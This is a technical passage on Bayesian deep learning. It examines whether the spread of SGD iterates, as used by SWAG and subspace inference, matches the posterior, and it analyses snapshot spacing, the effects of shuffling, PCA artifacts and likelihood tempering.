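With equal noise, the spread is 2.5 times too large in the two flatter directions and five times too large in the sharpest. Lowering η to 0.004 would correct the first two and nearly correct the third. With proportional noise, the spread is 500 times too large in the sharpest direction and 40 times too small in the flattest, even if SGD runs for the many epochs it needs to reach a stationary state there. No learning rate can correct every direction. The best compromise by the formula above is η = 0.00012, which makes every variance about 0.6, three times too large in the sharpest direction and more than 3,000 times too small in the flattest.

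The last column uses another result from Mandt and colleagues, who showed that averages of iterates can, under certain assumptions, act as posterior samples, with one effectively independent sample per pass through the data. In one direction, averaging over n steps reduces the variance to about s²/(nλ²). If s² = λ/b and the average covers one epoch, so that n = N/b, this equals the posterior variance, 1/(Nλ). But this works only in directions where the weights cross the bowl many times within an epoch. In the flattest direction they hardly move in that time, so the average is no better than a single iterate. SWAG stores single iterates, though Maddox and colleagues also tried estimates based on averages over blocks of iterates and saw no improvement.

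### Deep networks break the assumptions

Maddox and colleagues tested the assumptions on the networks they used for SWAG. At the end of training, the Hessian of a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100 had eigenvalues from −272 to 3,580. A negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downward along the corresponding eigenvector, so the loss was not bowl-shaped around the weights and the formula for V gives no stationary variance.

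The assumption that the noise covariance C is constant had more support. The total variance of the noise was almost constant during the phase with a constant learning rate, although, as they point out, individual entries of C can change while the total stays the same. Without data augmentation, C can't be full rank, because 50,000 images supply at most 50,000 different gradients, which can't span a space of millions of dimensions.

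The theory also gave a learning rate that was too high, between 1 and 4, where practitioners would use 0.1 or less. This is probably because the formula divides by the average noise per weight, and millions of directions have almost no noise. Maddox and colleagues suggest replacing d, the number of weights, with an effective number of parameters.

Gross, Raulf and Räth (2024), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, describe an extreme case. A single-layer linear network with more weights than training examples can fit every example exactly. Each example's gradient is then zero at the solution, so the gradient noise disappears and the weights stop moving. The iterates have no spread, while the posterior remains as wide as the prior in every direction the data leave undetermined. In image classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the gradient noise also shrinks as the fit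 improves, but it doesn't disappear because the loss never reaches zero.

Maddox and colleagues responded by examining the posterior directly. They moved the weights of the 164-layer network away from the SWA solution along the leading directions of SWAG's covariance and plotted the regularized loss, which is the negative log-posterior up to scale and a constant. The posterior looked close to Gaussian in these directions and was wider along those with larger SWAG variance. Other networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 gave similar results.

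The plots are good evidence that the posterior has a simple shape near the SWA solution in the few directions they cover. They are weaker evidence that SWAG gets the scale right, since Izmailov and colleagues found that it overestimated the variance along the first component in the same kind of network. Maddox and colleagues anticipated the objection that SGD should move most in sharp directions. They answered it by running SGD on a two-dimensional bowl-shaped loss, where the iterates followed the correct Gaussian distribution. But the noise in that example was equal in both directions, which is the only case in which the theory predicts that result.

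### More spread in sharper directions

Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, found that the relation between spread and curvature was the reverse of the posterior's. They trained a small network on MNIST until the loss was low and changing slowly. They then tracked the 2,500 weights between its two hidden layers for ten epochs and split the movement into principal components, the same directions an SVD of the centered iterates would give. For each component they recorded the variance of the weights and the flatness F, which is the width of the region where the loss stays below e (about 2.7) times its value at the solution.

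In the network tested, the SGD variance fell roughly as F⁻⁴, where F is the width of the valley. In a quadratic bowl, the posterior variance grows as F². Where the valley is twice as wide, the posterior variance is therefore four times as large, while the SGD variance is about a sixteenth as large.

Feng and Tu's explanation is that each batch has its own loss surface, with its minimum in a slightly different place. These surfaces have larger gradients in sharp directions, so the weights diffuse faster there. The calculation covers times too short for the weights to be pulled back to the center, and it predicts that the variance scales as F⁻², in proportion to curvature. They attribute the gap between this exponent and the measured one to simplifications in the theory.

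The formula of Ignashin and colleagues gives the same proportionality for short runs, because nearly flat directions are still spreading when the run ends. For long runs it gives the constant variance derived above. To test this, they started 50 runs of SGD from one point in a small language model with 6.6 million weights and measured the spread in the 20 sharpest directions. The variance leveled off at a value roughly independent of curvature and proportional to the learning rate. This result is the most direct support for the proportional-noise column of the table, but it covers only sharp directions.

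Gross and colleagues found a different mechanism that also works in the stationary state. In a two-layer linear network, the coupling between the layers is enough to produce more variance in sharper directions, a relation that is absent with a single layer. They also warn that the proportionality between noise and curvature is exact only with infinite data. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) supports this warning with measurements. The leading directions of the Hessian and of the gradients' second moment overlapped, but their eigenvalues differed substantially.

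Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that the inverse variance-flatness relation is not a paradox. A physical particle at constant temperature spreads more where its energy surface is flatter. SGD does the same with respect to the right energy function, but when the noise is uneven, that function is not the loss. This settles the question for physics but not for Bayesian inference, because the loss defines the posterior. Xiong and colleagues also failed to reproduce the inverse relation in their simulations. However, they used the stationary theory to calculate the curvature from the weights' fluctuations instead of measuring it, so the calculated curvatures would be wrong if some directions had not reached a stationary state.

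The plots of Maddox and colleagues still conflict with Feng and Tu's result. The networks differ greatly in size, and Feng and Tu followed only one layer, so each finding may be correct for its own case. Neither supports a general rule that the spread of the iterates has the same shape as the posterior, and the theory gives good reason to expect that it doesn't.

### Large gradients, small movements

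Even if the spread of SGD iterates has the wrong scale, its directions might still be useful. One hope was that SGD moves mainly in the few directions that most affect the predictions.

The Hessian of a classifier with k classes typically has about k large eigenvalues and a great many small ones. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found that, soon after training starts, the gradient lies almost entirely in the space spanned by the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues. This space changes little over long stretches of training, although individual eigenvectors within it sometimes rotate fast. The space spanned by the next k eigenvectors changes quickly. Maddox and colleagues cited this result as implying that the SGD trajectory covers the directions in which predictions change rapidly.

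To test the idea, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, trained networks with ordinary SGD until the gradient lay mostly in the sharp directions, and then kept only the part of each update in those directions. Training stopped making progress. When they instead removed that part and kept the small remainder, the loss fell as fast as before. They found the same result in a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer, and with momentum and Adam. The effect was not limited to the end of training, since the convolutional network's training accuracy was only about 53% when they changed the updates.

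Batch noise explains the difference. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to gradients over the full training set, the alignment with the sharp directions disappeared almost immediately. They picture the loss as a steep valley with a gently sloping floor. Noise repeatedly pushes the weights slightly up the walls, where the large gradient sends them back down. These movements largely cancel, so progress comes from small, consistent steps along the floor.

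In their two-dimensional example, the loss is ½(1000x² + y²), the learning rate is 0.0001, and both coordinates start at 1. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely along x. Yet over 20,000 steps y falls from 1 to about 0.14, while x drops almost immediately to within a few hundredths of zero and stays there. An SVD of all the iterates would put more than 99% of the variance along y, even though x dominates the gradient.

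Later work supports this picture. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives a range of step sizes for which an update within the sharp directions fails to lower the loss while an update in the other directions lowers it. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks trained without the sharp directions from the start often matched the accuracy of ordinary SGD, but training frequently diverged at larger learning rates. Updates in the sharp directions therefore seem to matter for stability, even if they contribute little to progress.

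### A random walk has leading components too

People often take it as a sign of structure that a few components account for most of the iterates' variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a walk with no structure at all has the same property. Suppose that each step is an independent random vector with zero mean, and that the noise covers far more dimensions than there are steps. For a long walk, the share of the variance in component k is

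$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first component accounts for 61% of the variance, the second for 15% and the third for 7%.

The proof uses the matrix of inner products between positions at different times. In high dimensions, independent steps are almost perpendicular, so this matrix depends only on how many steps two positions share. The principal components over time are therefore cosine waves, and the slowest, which completes half a cycle over the whole walk, has the most variance. Plotting one component against another gives smooth, regular curves that could easily be mistaken for a feature of the loss.

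The result also applies to the 20 snapshots used in subspace inference. If 20 positions of such a walk are centered on their mean, the exact shares of the variance along the top five principal components are 61%, 15%, 7%, 4% and 3%. Five directions therefore contain 90% of the variance even when the walk has no preferred direction. A second walk would give the same shares, but its five directions would be nearly perpendicular to the first five.

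In Feng and Tu's network, the first component was a steady drift, and the next 34 contained about 90% of the remaining variance. That is no more concentrated than one would expect from noise, although Feng and Tu took it to suggest that SGD moves in a low-dimensional space. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that when a random walk has a drift, the drift takes over the first component and leaves an ordinary random walk in the others. By their formula, the first 34 components of a random walk contain about 98% of the variance. The comparison is rough because Feng and Tu's run had more steps than dimensions.

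In a quadratic bowl, the share of variance in each principal component depends on how strongly the walk is pulled back toward the minimum. With a weak pull, the early part of the walk still looks like a free random walk. As the pull becomes strong enough to make successive positions independent, the shares even out. Twenty independent draws from a posterior with thousands of comparable directions would give 19 components with about 5% of the variance each. A steep decline can therefore mean either that the posterior is wide in only a few directions or that the snapshots are too closely related to count as draws from it, and the shares alone aren't enough to determine which. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their results with a linear model trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, and found that the variances resembled those of a random walk with drift.

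### What the SVD picks out, and what it leaves

A single component can capture a movement that continues over many snapshots. In sharp directions, the weights bounce back and forth many times between snapshots, so each snapshot is nearly unrelated to the last and the movement is spread over all the components. The leading components are therefore likely to capture any steady drift, followed by slow wandering in directions where the loss curves gently.

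The drift may affect calibration. In Feng and Tu's network, moving along the first component increased the gap between the output for the correct class and the others, which roughly means the network became more confident. If this holds for larger networks, the first subspace coordinate acts somewhat like the τ of temperature scaling, and inference over it averages networks with different levels of confidence. That could improve calibration without telling us much about which other functions fit the data.

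The sharpest directions will be mostly absent from the subspace. This can matter for predictions because the outputs are very sensitive to these directions, even though the posterior is very narrow along them. If the squared sensitivity grows in proportion to the curvature λ while the posterior variance falls as 1/(Nλ), a sharp direction adds about as much uncertainty to typical predictions as a gently curved one.

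At the other extreme, the training data don't constrain some directions at all. In MNIST, some pixels at the edge of the image are black in every training example. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel always has a gradient of zero, so gradient noise never moves it and weight decay can only shrink it toward zero. Its posterior is the same as its prior, which is as wide as a posterior gets in this model. But the weight is effectively the same in every snapshot, so the subspace holds it fixed, like the third weight in the toy example. This makes no difference for ordinary digits, where the pixel is black. If a test image has a bright spot there, networks drawn from the full posterior would disagree about it, while those drawn from the subspace would all treat the spot in nearly the same way.

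## Theory and measurement: how far apart to store the iterates

Stored snapshots record only part of SGD's movement, and which part depends on when the program saves them. Snapshots a few steps apart are nearly identical, so 20 of them hold little more information than one. Wider spacing avoids this but takes more training, since 20 snapshots at ten-epoch intervals need 200 epochs. In that time the weights may drift away from the region whose shape the snapshots should describe.

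The usual practice is to save one snapshot per epoch and keep the last 20. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues started from fully trained networks, continued SGD for ten epochs and saved four snapshots per epoch, so the last 20 covered five epochs. Spacing snapshots by epoch is easy to program, but the time SGD takes to reach a new position depends on the learning rate and the curvature of the loss.

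### How long iterates stay correlated

Return to the model of a single direction with curvature λ, in which x_{t+1} = (1 − ηλ)x_t − ηξ_t. Assume for now that there is no momentum and that the noise ξ is independent from step to step. The new noise is then unrelated to x_t, so the covariance between x_t and x_{t+1} is (1 − ηλ) times the stationary variance V. Each further step multiplies it by the same factor. After c steps, the correlation is

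$$r(c) = (1-\eta\lambda)^{c} \approx e^{-\eta\lambda c}$$

With batches of 128 images, an epoch on CIFAR-10 has 390 full batches. Suppose the learning rate is 0.05 and snapshots are stored once per epoch. In a direction with λ = 1, the correlation between neighboring snapshots is 0.95³⁹⁰, or about two in a billion, so they are effectively independent. In a direction with λ = 0.01, the correlation is 0.9995³⁹⁰ = 0.82.

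To see what this does to the amount of information, suppose we use M snapshots to estimate the center of the bowl. If neighbors have correlation r and M is large, the estimate is as precise as one from

$$M_{\mathrm{eff}} = M\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent snapshots. For M = 20 and r = 0.82, this gives 1.9. The formula is slightly too pessimistic for a short series, and the exact sum gives 2.6. Correlation also makes the spread look too small, because snapshots that lie close together lie close to their own mean. The table shows both effects for 20 snapshots, one per epoch.

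| Curvature λ | Correlation between neighbors | Equivalent number of independent snapshots | Expected variance around their own mean, as a share of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 20 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 15 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 2.6 | 65% |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 1.1 | 12% |

SWAG and subspace inference measure deviations from a longer-running mean, which recovers some of the missing spread but doesn't make the snapshots more independent. With only two or three independent positions, the direction the SVD finds among many equally flat ones depends largely on chance in that run.

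Wider spacing reduces the correlation between snapshots but requires much more training. At λ = 0.01, lowering the correlation to 0.05 takes about 6,000 steps, or 15 epochs, between snapshots. Collecting twenty snapshots would take more than 300 epochs, as long as the whole VGG-16 run described earlier. At λ = 0.001, it would take ten times as long.

Momentum reduces the correlation between iterates somewhat. In flat directions, SGD with momentum β behaves roughly like plain SGD with learning rate η/(1 − β). A learning rate of 0.01 with momentum 0.9 therefore acts like a rate of 0.1, and the correlation over one epoch at λ = 0.01 falls to 0.68.

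### Shuffling makes the noise cancel

Ordinary training breaks the assumption of independent noise because it shuffles the dataset at the start of each epoch and then uses each example exactly once. Kühn and Rosenow (2023) worked out how this affects the spread of the weights in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

Hold the weights fixed and let B be the number of batches in an epoch. The B batch gradients average to the full gradient, so their noise terms add up to exactly zero. Suppose there are four batches with noise 3, −1, −1 and −1. If the first batch has noise 3, each of the others must have −1. More generally, two different batches from the same epoch have a correlation of −1/(B − 1). Two steps that are h apart fall in the same epoch with probability (B − h)/B. Multiplying the two gives the autocorrelation formula, where s² is the noise variance along the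 direction:

$$\mathrm{cov}(\xi_t,\xi_{t+h}) = s^2 \times \begin{cases} 1 & h = 0\\[2pt] -\dfrac{B-|h|}{B(B-1)} & 1 \le |h| \le B\\[6pt] 0 & |h| > B \end{cases}$$

Each negative correlation is tiny, about a thousandth when B is 1,000, but together they make the pushes cancel completely over an epoch. This hardly matters in a sharp direction, because the curvature erases the effect of each push within a few steps. In a flat direction, the effects last long enough for later batches in the epoch to undo them.

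Kühn and Rosenow find a crossover between the two cases at a curvature of

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{cross}} = \frac{3(1-\beta)}{\eta B}$$

In directions with curvature above the crossover, the variance is about the same as with independent noise. Below it, the variance is about η²s²B/6(1 − β)², which depends on the curvature only through s². If s² is proportional to the curvature λ, the variance is constant in sharp directions and proportional to λ in flat ones. The posterior has its largest variance in flat directions, so shuffling worsens the mismatch between SGD's spread and the posterior.

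They tested the theory on LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 137,000 weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with momentum 0.9 and 1,000 batches per epoch. They then ran 20 more epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.0007 and tracked the weights along the 5,000 Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The weights were still moving at a nearly steady speed, and they subtracted this drift before computing variances.

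The measured noise correlations matched the formula. The crossover at these settings is at a curvature of about 0.43, and only 35 of the 5,000 directions had a higher curvature. Below the crossover, the variance grew as λ to the power 1.08, against a predicted power of 1. Results were similar for other learning rates, momentum values and batch sizes, and for 400 directions in a 20-layer residual network. The networks were all small, and the learning rate during the measurements was far below the rates used to collect snapshots. The theory allows for higher rates, which move the crossover to a lower curvature.

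### An artifact of principal components

Feng and Tu found a much steeper relation between variance and curvature. Part of the difference is due to principal component analysis, according to Kühn and Rosenow, who simulated 12,000 steps of SGD in a 2,500-dimensional bowl with the same curvature and noise in every direction. The variance was equal along the original axes, as it should be, but varied strongly along the principal components of the run.

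As with the random walks of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, the principal components are the directions in which the run happened to move furthest. This was also true of real weights in LeNet's first layer, where the variance grew as λ^1.02 along Hessian eigenvectors but as λ^1.54 along principal components.

Subspace inference is probably more susceptible to this artifact, since it uses the principal components of only 20 snapshots. It also multiplies each direction by its singular value, so chance differences in how far SGD moved along each direction change the width of the prior.

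### What shuffling implies for snapshots at epoch ends

Kühn and Rosenow averaged the variance over all steps and did not study stored snapshots. Their model has a consequence for snapshots taken exactly at the end of an epoch, but this is an inference from the model that they did not measure.

Without momentum, the position at the end of an epoch that began at x₀ is

$$x_B = (1-\eta\lambda)^B x_0 \;-\; \eta\sum_{t=0}^{B-1}(1-\eta\lambda)^{B-1-t}\,\xi_t$$

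In a flat direction, the factors multiplying the noise are all close to 1, so the sum is close to the unweighted sum of the noise, which is zero. The noise moves the weights away from their starting point during the epoch and returns them almost to it by the end. After n steps in a perfectly flat direction, the variance of this displacement is η²s²n(B − n)/(B − 1), which peaks in the middle of the epoch and is zero at the end.

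A snapshot at the end of the epoch therefore records the weights when the noise has moved them least. The next table gives the variance as a fraction of its value under independent noise, again with η = 0.05 and B = 390.

| Curvature λ | Averaged over all steps | At epoch ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 0.3% |

At λ = 0.01, snapshots saved at random points within an epoch would have about 20 times the variance of those saved at its end. Neighboring epoch-end snapshots would still have a correlation of 0.82, because reshuffling each epoch doesn't change how slowly the curvature pulls the weights back.

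The cancellation is less complete in practice. Image classifiers usually train on randomly cropped and flipped images, so the same example gives a somewhat different gradient each time, and that part of the noise does not cancel. The gradients also change as the weights move during the epoch. Even so, the remaining differences between epoch-end snapshots in flat directions probably come more from steady drift than the independent-noise theory suggests. The snapshots keep nearly all their spread in sharp directions.

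### When flat directions keep spreading

Ignashin and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in May 2026. In their analysis, the variance in nearly flat directions is not held down but keeps growing as training continues. They assume sampling with replacement, in which each batch is a fresh draw from the whole dataset. Nothing then forces later batches to undo earlier ones. If the curvature is close to zero, each step simply adds its own noise, and after n steps the variance is

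$$V_n \approx \eta^2 s^2 n$$

Their formula implies that the variance in such directions never settles if the curvature λ is zero or negative, at least for as long as the quadratic approximation holds. Many directions in their networks had zero or negative curvature. If λ is positive, growth slows once n is well past 1/(ηλ) and the variance eventually levels off, so their description of such directions as having no stationary distribution is stronger than the formula supports. With η = 0.05, 1/(ηλ) is about five CIFAR-10 epochs at λ = 0.01 and about 50 at λ = 0.001. They observed the growth directly only in two very small networks, with 386 and about 960 weights.

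The sampling scheme explains most of the conflict. Over 20 epochs in a perfectly flat direction, sampling with replacement builds up a variance of 20η²s²B. With shuffling, the variance averaged over the steps is η²s²B/6, which is 120 times smaller and doesn't grow with more epochs. Each group also tried the other's scheme. When Kühn and Rosenow switched to sampling with replacement, the negative correlations vanished, and the variance stayed constant down to much lower curvatures. It still fell in the flattest directions, which they attributed to the run's limited length. Ignashin and colleagues ran both schemes from the same starting network, with everything else unchanged. Shuffling strongly reduced the spread but left the average path almost the same.

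The two groups also measured variance differently. Ignashin and colleagues compared many runs from one starting point, while Kühn and Rosenow followed a single run over time and removed its drift. SWAG and subspace inference also follow a single run, usually with shuffling, so Kühn and Rosenow's analysis fits them better, although neither method removes the drift. Sampling with replacement is the better model for a run that covers only a small part of one epoch, because shuffling cancels the noise only near the end of the epoch.

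### How long a window to keep

M snapshots spaced c steps apart cover a window of about Mc steps. If SGD samples with replacement, the variance of the snapshots in a nearly flat direction is proportional to the length of the window. Keeping 40 epochs instead of 20 therefore doubles this variance, although the posterior is the same.

Shuffling removes this growth but not the growth from drift. If the weights move at a steady speed, their variance over the window increases with the square of its length. Kühn and Rosenow found that the drift was close to linear over 20 epochs. They caution that the drift's speed changes over longer periods, and that subtracting a straight line may then leave more variance in flat directions than their theory predicts. Weight decay pulls the weights back, but at their settings it would take on the order of a thousand epochs to have much effect in directions where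 the data add no curvature to the loss.

The spread of the iterates in flat directions therefore depends partly on the length of the collection window. SWAG takes its scale from this spread, so that scale is partly arbitrary. Subspace inference can correct a scale that is too large, but the window still affects which directions it uses. A long window favors directions in which the iterates drift, while a short one contains too few independent positions to describe the slow directions.

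### A precedent from statistics

Statisticians faced the same problem when they tried to compute confidence intervals for simpler models trained with SGD. In *Statistical Inference for Model Parameters in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2016), Chen, Lee and colleagues wanted to estimate the uncertainty of the average of all the iterates, using only the iterates themselves. An ordinary sample covariance doesn't work because it ignores the strong correlations between neighboring iterates, as *Online Covariance Matrix Estimation in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) explains.

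Their solution, called batch means, divides the run into consecutive blocks of iterates (the "batches" of the name, not batches of training examples). It discards the first block, whose iterates are still far from the optimum, averages the iterates within each of the others, and computes a weighted covariance of those averages. The blocks must be long enough for the averages of distant blocks to be nearly independent. In this setting the learning rate falls over time, which makes neighboring iterates more correlated, so later blocks are longer.

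Singh, Shukla and Vats (2023), in *On the Utility of Equal Batch Sizes for Inference*, give the bound on correlation behind this choice. For two iterates j and k, it is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\lambda_{\min}\sum_{i=j+1}^{k}\eta_i\Bigr)$$

where λ_min is the smallest curvature in any direction. With a constant learning rate, this is the earlier formula for r(c). The bound shows that the sum of the learning rates between two snapshots is a better measure of spacing than the number of steps. A spacing of one epoch at a rate of 0.05 is equivalent to five epochs at 0.01.

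Singh and colleagues also note that longer blocks mean fewer blocks in a run of fixed length, which makes the covariance estimate noisy or even singular. For long runs in which the learning rate falls as t^(−α), they recommend blocks whose length grows as n^((1+α)/2), where n is the number of steps. With α = 0.51, a run of a million steps would have about 30 blocks, up to a constant factor. Even with well-chosen blocks, the estimate tends to be too small in any finite run, so they add a correction for this bias.

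The exact block lengths may matter less than the total length of the run. *On Constructing Confidence Region for Model Parameters in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019) compared blocks of increasing, equal and decreasing length. For all three, the coverage of its 95% confidence regions approached 95% as the number of steps grew.

These results don't carry over directly to neural networks. The confidence regions in that last comparison require more blocks than weights, so the largest network that Izmailov and colleagues used would need over 36 million. Chen and colleagues assume that the loss curves upward in every direction. If λ_min is zero or negative, as in the network that Maddox and colleagues examined, their bound doesn't guarantee independence at any spacing.

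Shuffling causes a further problem, which again follows from the model of Kühn and Rosenow although they don't discuss it. Adding up the SGD updates over one full epoch removes the noise entirely, and the average position during that epoch is

$$\bar x = \frac{x_0 - x_B}{\eta\lambda B}$$

At λ = 1 with the settings used above, the variance of this average is about 5% of its value under independent noise. Mandt and colleagues showed, assuming independent noise, that averages over one epoch can act as posterior samples. With shuffling, the averages would be far too close together, even in the sharp directions where the argument should work best. This may be one reason Maddox and colleagues saw no improvement from batch means, though they did not look into the cause.

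### Experiments on spacing, window and learning rate

There is little direct evidence on how these choices affect calibration. Maddox and colleagues list the spacing c among SWAG's inputs, but the settings they tested were the rank, the number of draws, the scale of the covariance and batch normalization. The test of rank comes closest to a test of window length, because the rank is the number of snapshots whose deviations SWAG keeps. On CIFAR-100 with a 56-layer network, they compared a rank of 20 with a rank that grew to 140 by the end of training. Both versions were more accurate than averaging the predictions of the raw snapshots, and 20 snapshots were enough to match the accuracy of the SWA network. They reported only accuracy, so the two windows could have differed in calibration.

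In their experiments with language models, updating the mean of the weights after every batch instead of every epoch greatly improved perplexity, the exponential of the NLL per word. This is evidence for using more iterates to locate the center of the subspace, but it doesn't show how to space the snapshots that determine the directions.

They advise choosing the learning rate by likelihood on validation data, but their tests rescaled SWAG's covariance instead of training at several rates. Rescaling the covariance is nearly equivalent to changing the learning rate in the theory, but in a real network a different rate can also take SGD to a different region.

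Holodnak and Wollaber (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging*, tested whether using snapshots saved at the ends of epochs improves predictions. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a falling learning rate, followed by ten epochs at a small constant one. They then compared predictions from the final weights alone with predictions averaged over the networks saved at the end of each of those ten epochs. The Brier scores were almost identical, whether they used a single training run or combined as many as 16, so the ten networks evidently made nearly the same predictions.

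Holodnak and Wollaber suggest that a larger learning rate might help, and Maddox and colleagues' results support this. In their VGG-16 runs on CIFAR-100, averaging the predictions of snapshots from the high-rate phase gave an NLL of 0.90, compared with 1.73 for a conventionally trained network. The two studies use different networks and datasets, and NLL also reflects accuracy, so these results can't isolate the effect of the learning rate on calibration. The VGG-16 result does show that snapshots saved at epoch ends can differ usefully.

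None of these experiments measures how the spacing of the stored deviations affects ECE or interval coverage. A first test would need only one training run. The program could save snapshots in the middle and at the end of each epoch, build one subspace from the mid-epoch snapshots and another from the end-of-epoch snapshots, and compare their calibration. If the noise cancels as the theory predicts, the mid-epoch snapshots should spread further in flat directions.

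## Subspace dimension, temperature and posteriors that are too narrow

Subspace inference fits only a few coordinates to the whole training set, however the snapshots are spaced. With tens of thousands of examples, the posterior over five coordinates is so narrow that the sampled networks barely differ, and their average is about as confident as a single network. Izmailov and colleagues encountered this problem in 2019 and divided the log-likelihood by a temperature T in the thousands to widen the posterior. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret T.

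### Five coordinates and 50,000 examples

Let λ be the curvature of the average loss per example along one coordinate z. As in the earlier quadratic bowl, the posterior variance under a broad prior is 1/(Nλ). For N = 50,000 and λ = 1 this is 0.00002, a standard deviation of 0.0045 in units where the prior's is 1 or 2. With a temperature T and a prior of width σ, the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(z \mid D) = \frac{1}{N\lambda/T + 1/\sigma^2}$$

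At T = 5,000, the 50,000 examples count as 10, so the variance rises to 0.1, or 0.09 with a σ = 1 prior.

In regression with label noise variance v and outputs that change linearly with the coordinates, each well-determined coordinate adds v/N to the predictive variance averaged over the N training inputs. Its curvature doesn't matter, because a coordinate with twice the effect on the outputs has half the posterior standard deviation, and the two cancel. K such coordinates therefore add Kv/N. With five coordinates and 50,000 examples, that is one ten-thousandth of the noise variance, which makes a 95% interval 0.005% wider. In the full weight space, the data can determine up to N directions, so the average added variance can be as high as v. Tempering multiplies the variance added in the subspace by T. At T = 5,000, the five coordinates add half the noise variance, which makes the interval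 22% wider.

*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) supports this with a proof that once a posterior concentrates around one point, its predictions become indistinguishable from those made at that point, and changing the temperature makes almost no difference. In the simplest test, with data drawn from a normal distribution, the distance between the predicted and true distributions barely changed as T varied from 0.01 to 100. The result still holds if T grows with the dataset, as long as N/T also grows without limit, so T has to be comparable to N before it changes the predictions much. McLatchie and colleagues say that full Bayesian neural networks never meet their assumptions, but a model with five coordinates around one good solution comes much closer.

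### Holding directions fixed removes variance

The small number of coordinates also narrows the predictions relative to the full posterior. Faller and Martin give a short proof for the linearized Gaussian case, in which the network's outputs are f(ŵ) + J(w − ŵ), where ŵ is the trained solution and J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The Laplace approximation over all the weights has covariance Ψ, so the epistemic covariance of the predictions is JΨJᵀ. If w can only move to ŵ + Pz, the posterior precision of z is PᵀΨ⁻¹P, and the epistemic covariance is

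$$\Sigma_P = J P\,(P^{\top}\Psi^{-1}P)^{-1}P^{\top}J^{\top}$$

To compare the two, define W = Ψ^(−1/2)P and B = W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ. B is symmetric and B² = B, so it is an orthogonal projection, and so is I − B. Substituting for P gives

$$\Psi - P\,(P^{\top}\Psi^{-1}P)^{-1}P^{\top} = \Psi^{1/2}(I-B)\,\Psi^{1/2}$$

Now take any combination u of the outputs, such as a single prediction. The difference between its two variances is

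$$u^{\top}\bigl(J\Psi J^{\top} - \Sigma_P\bigr)u = \bigl\|(I-B)\,\Psi^{1/2}J^{\top}u\bigr\|^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so no choice of P gives any prediction more epistemic variance than the full approximation does. By the same argument, adding columns to P can raise the variance but never lower it.

Holding some directions fixed can greatly reduce the predictive variance even if those directions don't affect the prediction. Suppose two weights each have posterior variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and a prediction equals the first weight. The prediction's full variance is 1. If the method holds the second weight fixed, the variance falls to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, because much of the first weight's variance is shared with the second.

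The two variances are equal when ΨJᵀu lies in the subspace, so a single well-chosen direction is enough to recover the full variance of one prediction. Other inputs generally need other directions, so the required K depends on how much those directions overlap.

The inequality requires the subspace model to use the same temperature as the full model and the full model's prior restricted to the subspace. Izmailov and colleagues use a different prior and a much higher temperature, so their predictions can be wider than those of the full posterior. The inequality also assumes that the network is linear in its weights. Real networks are not, so the predictions of sampled networks can spread more than the formula allows.

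### The temperatures in use

Izmailov and colleagues temper only the likelihood:

$$p_T(z \mid D) \;\propto\; p(D \mid z)^{1/T}\,p(z)$$

For images they used T = 5,000 in the five-dimensional subspaces, whether the directions were random or came from SGD snapshots, and T = 10,000 in the two-dimensional subspace containing a curve between two trained networks. They chose these values by cross-validation using VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 and kept them for the other architectures and for CIFAR-10. For regression they tuned T separately on each dataset, maximizing the average likelihood over three random validation splits.

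They also varied T for a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, using elliptical slice sampling in a five-dimensional snapshot subspace. Results were good for T between 1,000 and 10,000. Near T = 1, subspace inference did no better than ordinary training, and at very high T the predictions became less and less confident. T affected the NLL more than the accuracy. The pattern was the same on the elevators regression dataset, where a wide range of temperatures worked about equally well.

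The chosen temperatures fit the arithmetic above surprisingly well. With N = 50,000, KT/N is 0.5 for the five-dimensional subspaces and 0.4 for the curve. We would expect such similar values if tuning mainly sets the total disagreement between the sampled networks. But this could be a coincidence, since there are only two temperatures, both round numbers, and the formula comes from regression.

### More temperature means more prior

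Widening the likelihood gives the prior more influence. The next table applies the variance formula with N = 50,000 and σ = 1. Here λ is the curvature per unit of z, so it already includes the scaling by singular values.

| Curvature λ | T = 1 | T = 1,000 | T = 5,000 | T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

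With a prior variance of 1, the posterior at T = 5,000 and λ = 0.01 is nearly the same as the prior, so its variance depends mostly on the chosen prior width. Doubling the prior standard deviation σ from 1 to 2 raises the posterior variance from 0.91 to 2.9. At the same T but with λ = 1, doubling σ raises it only from 0.09 to 0.10.

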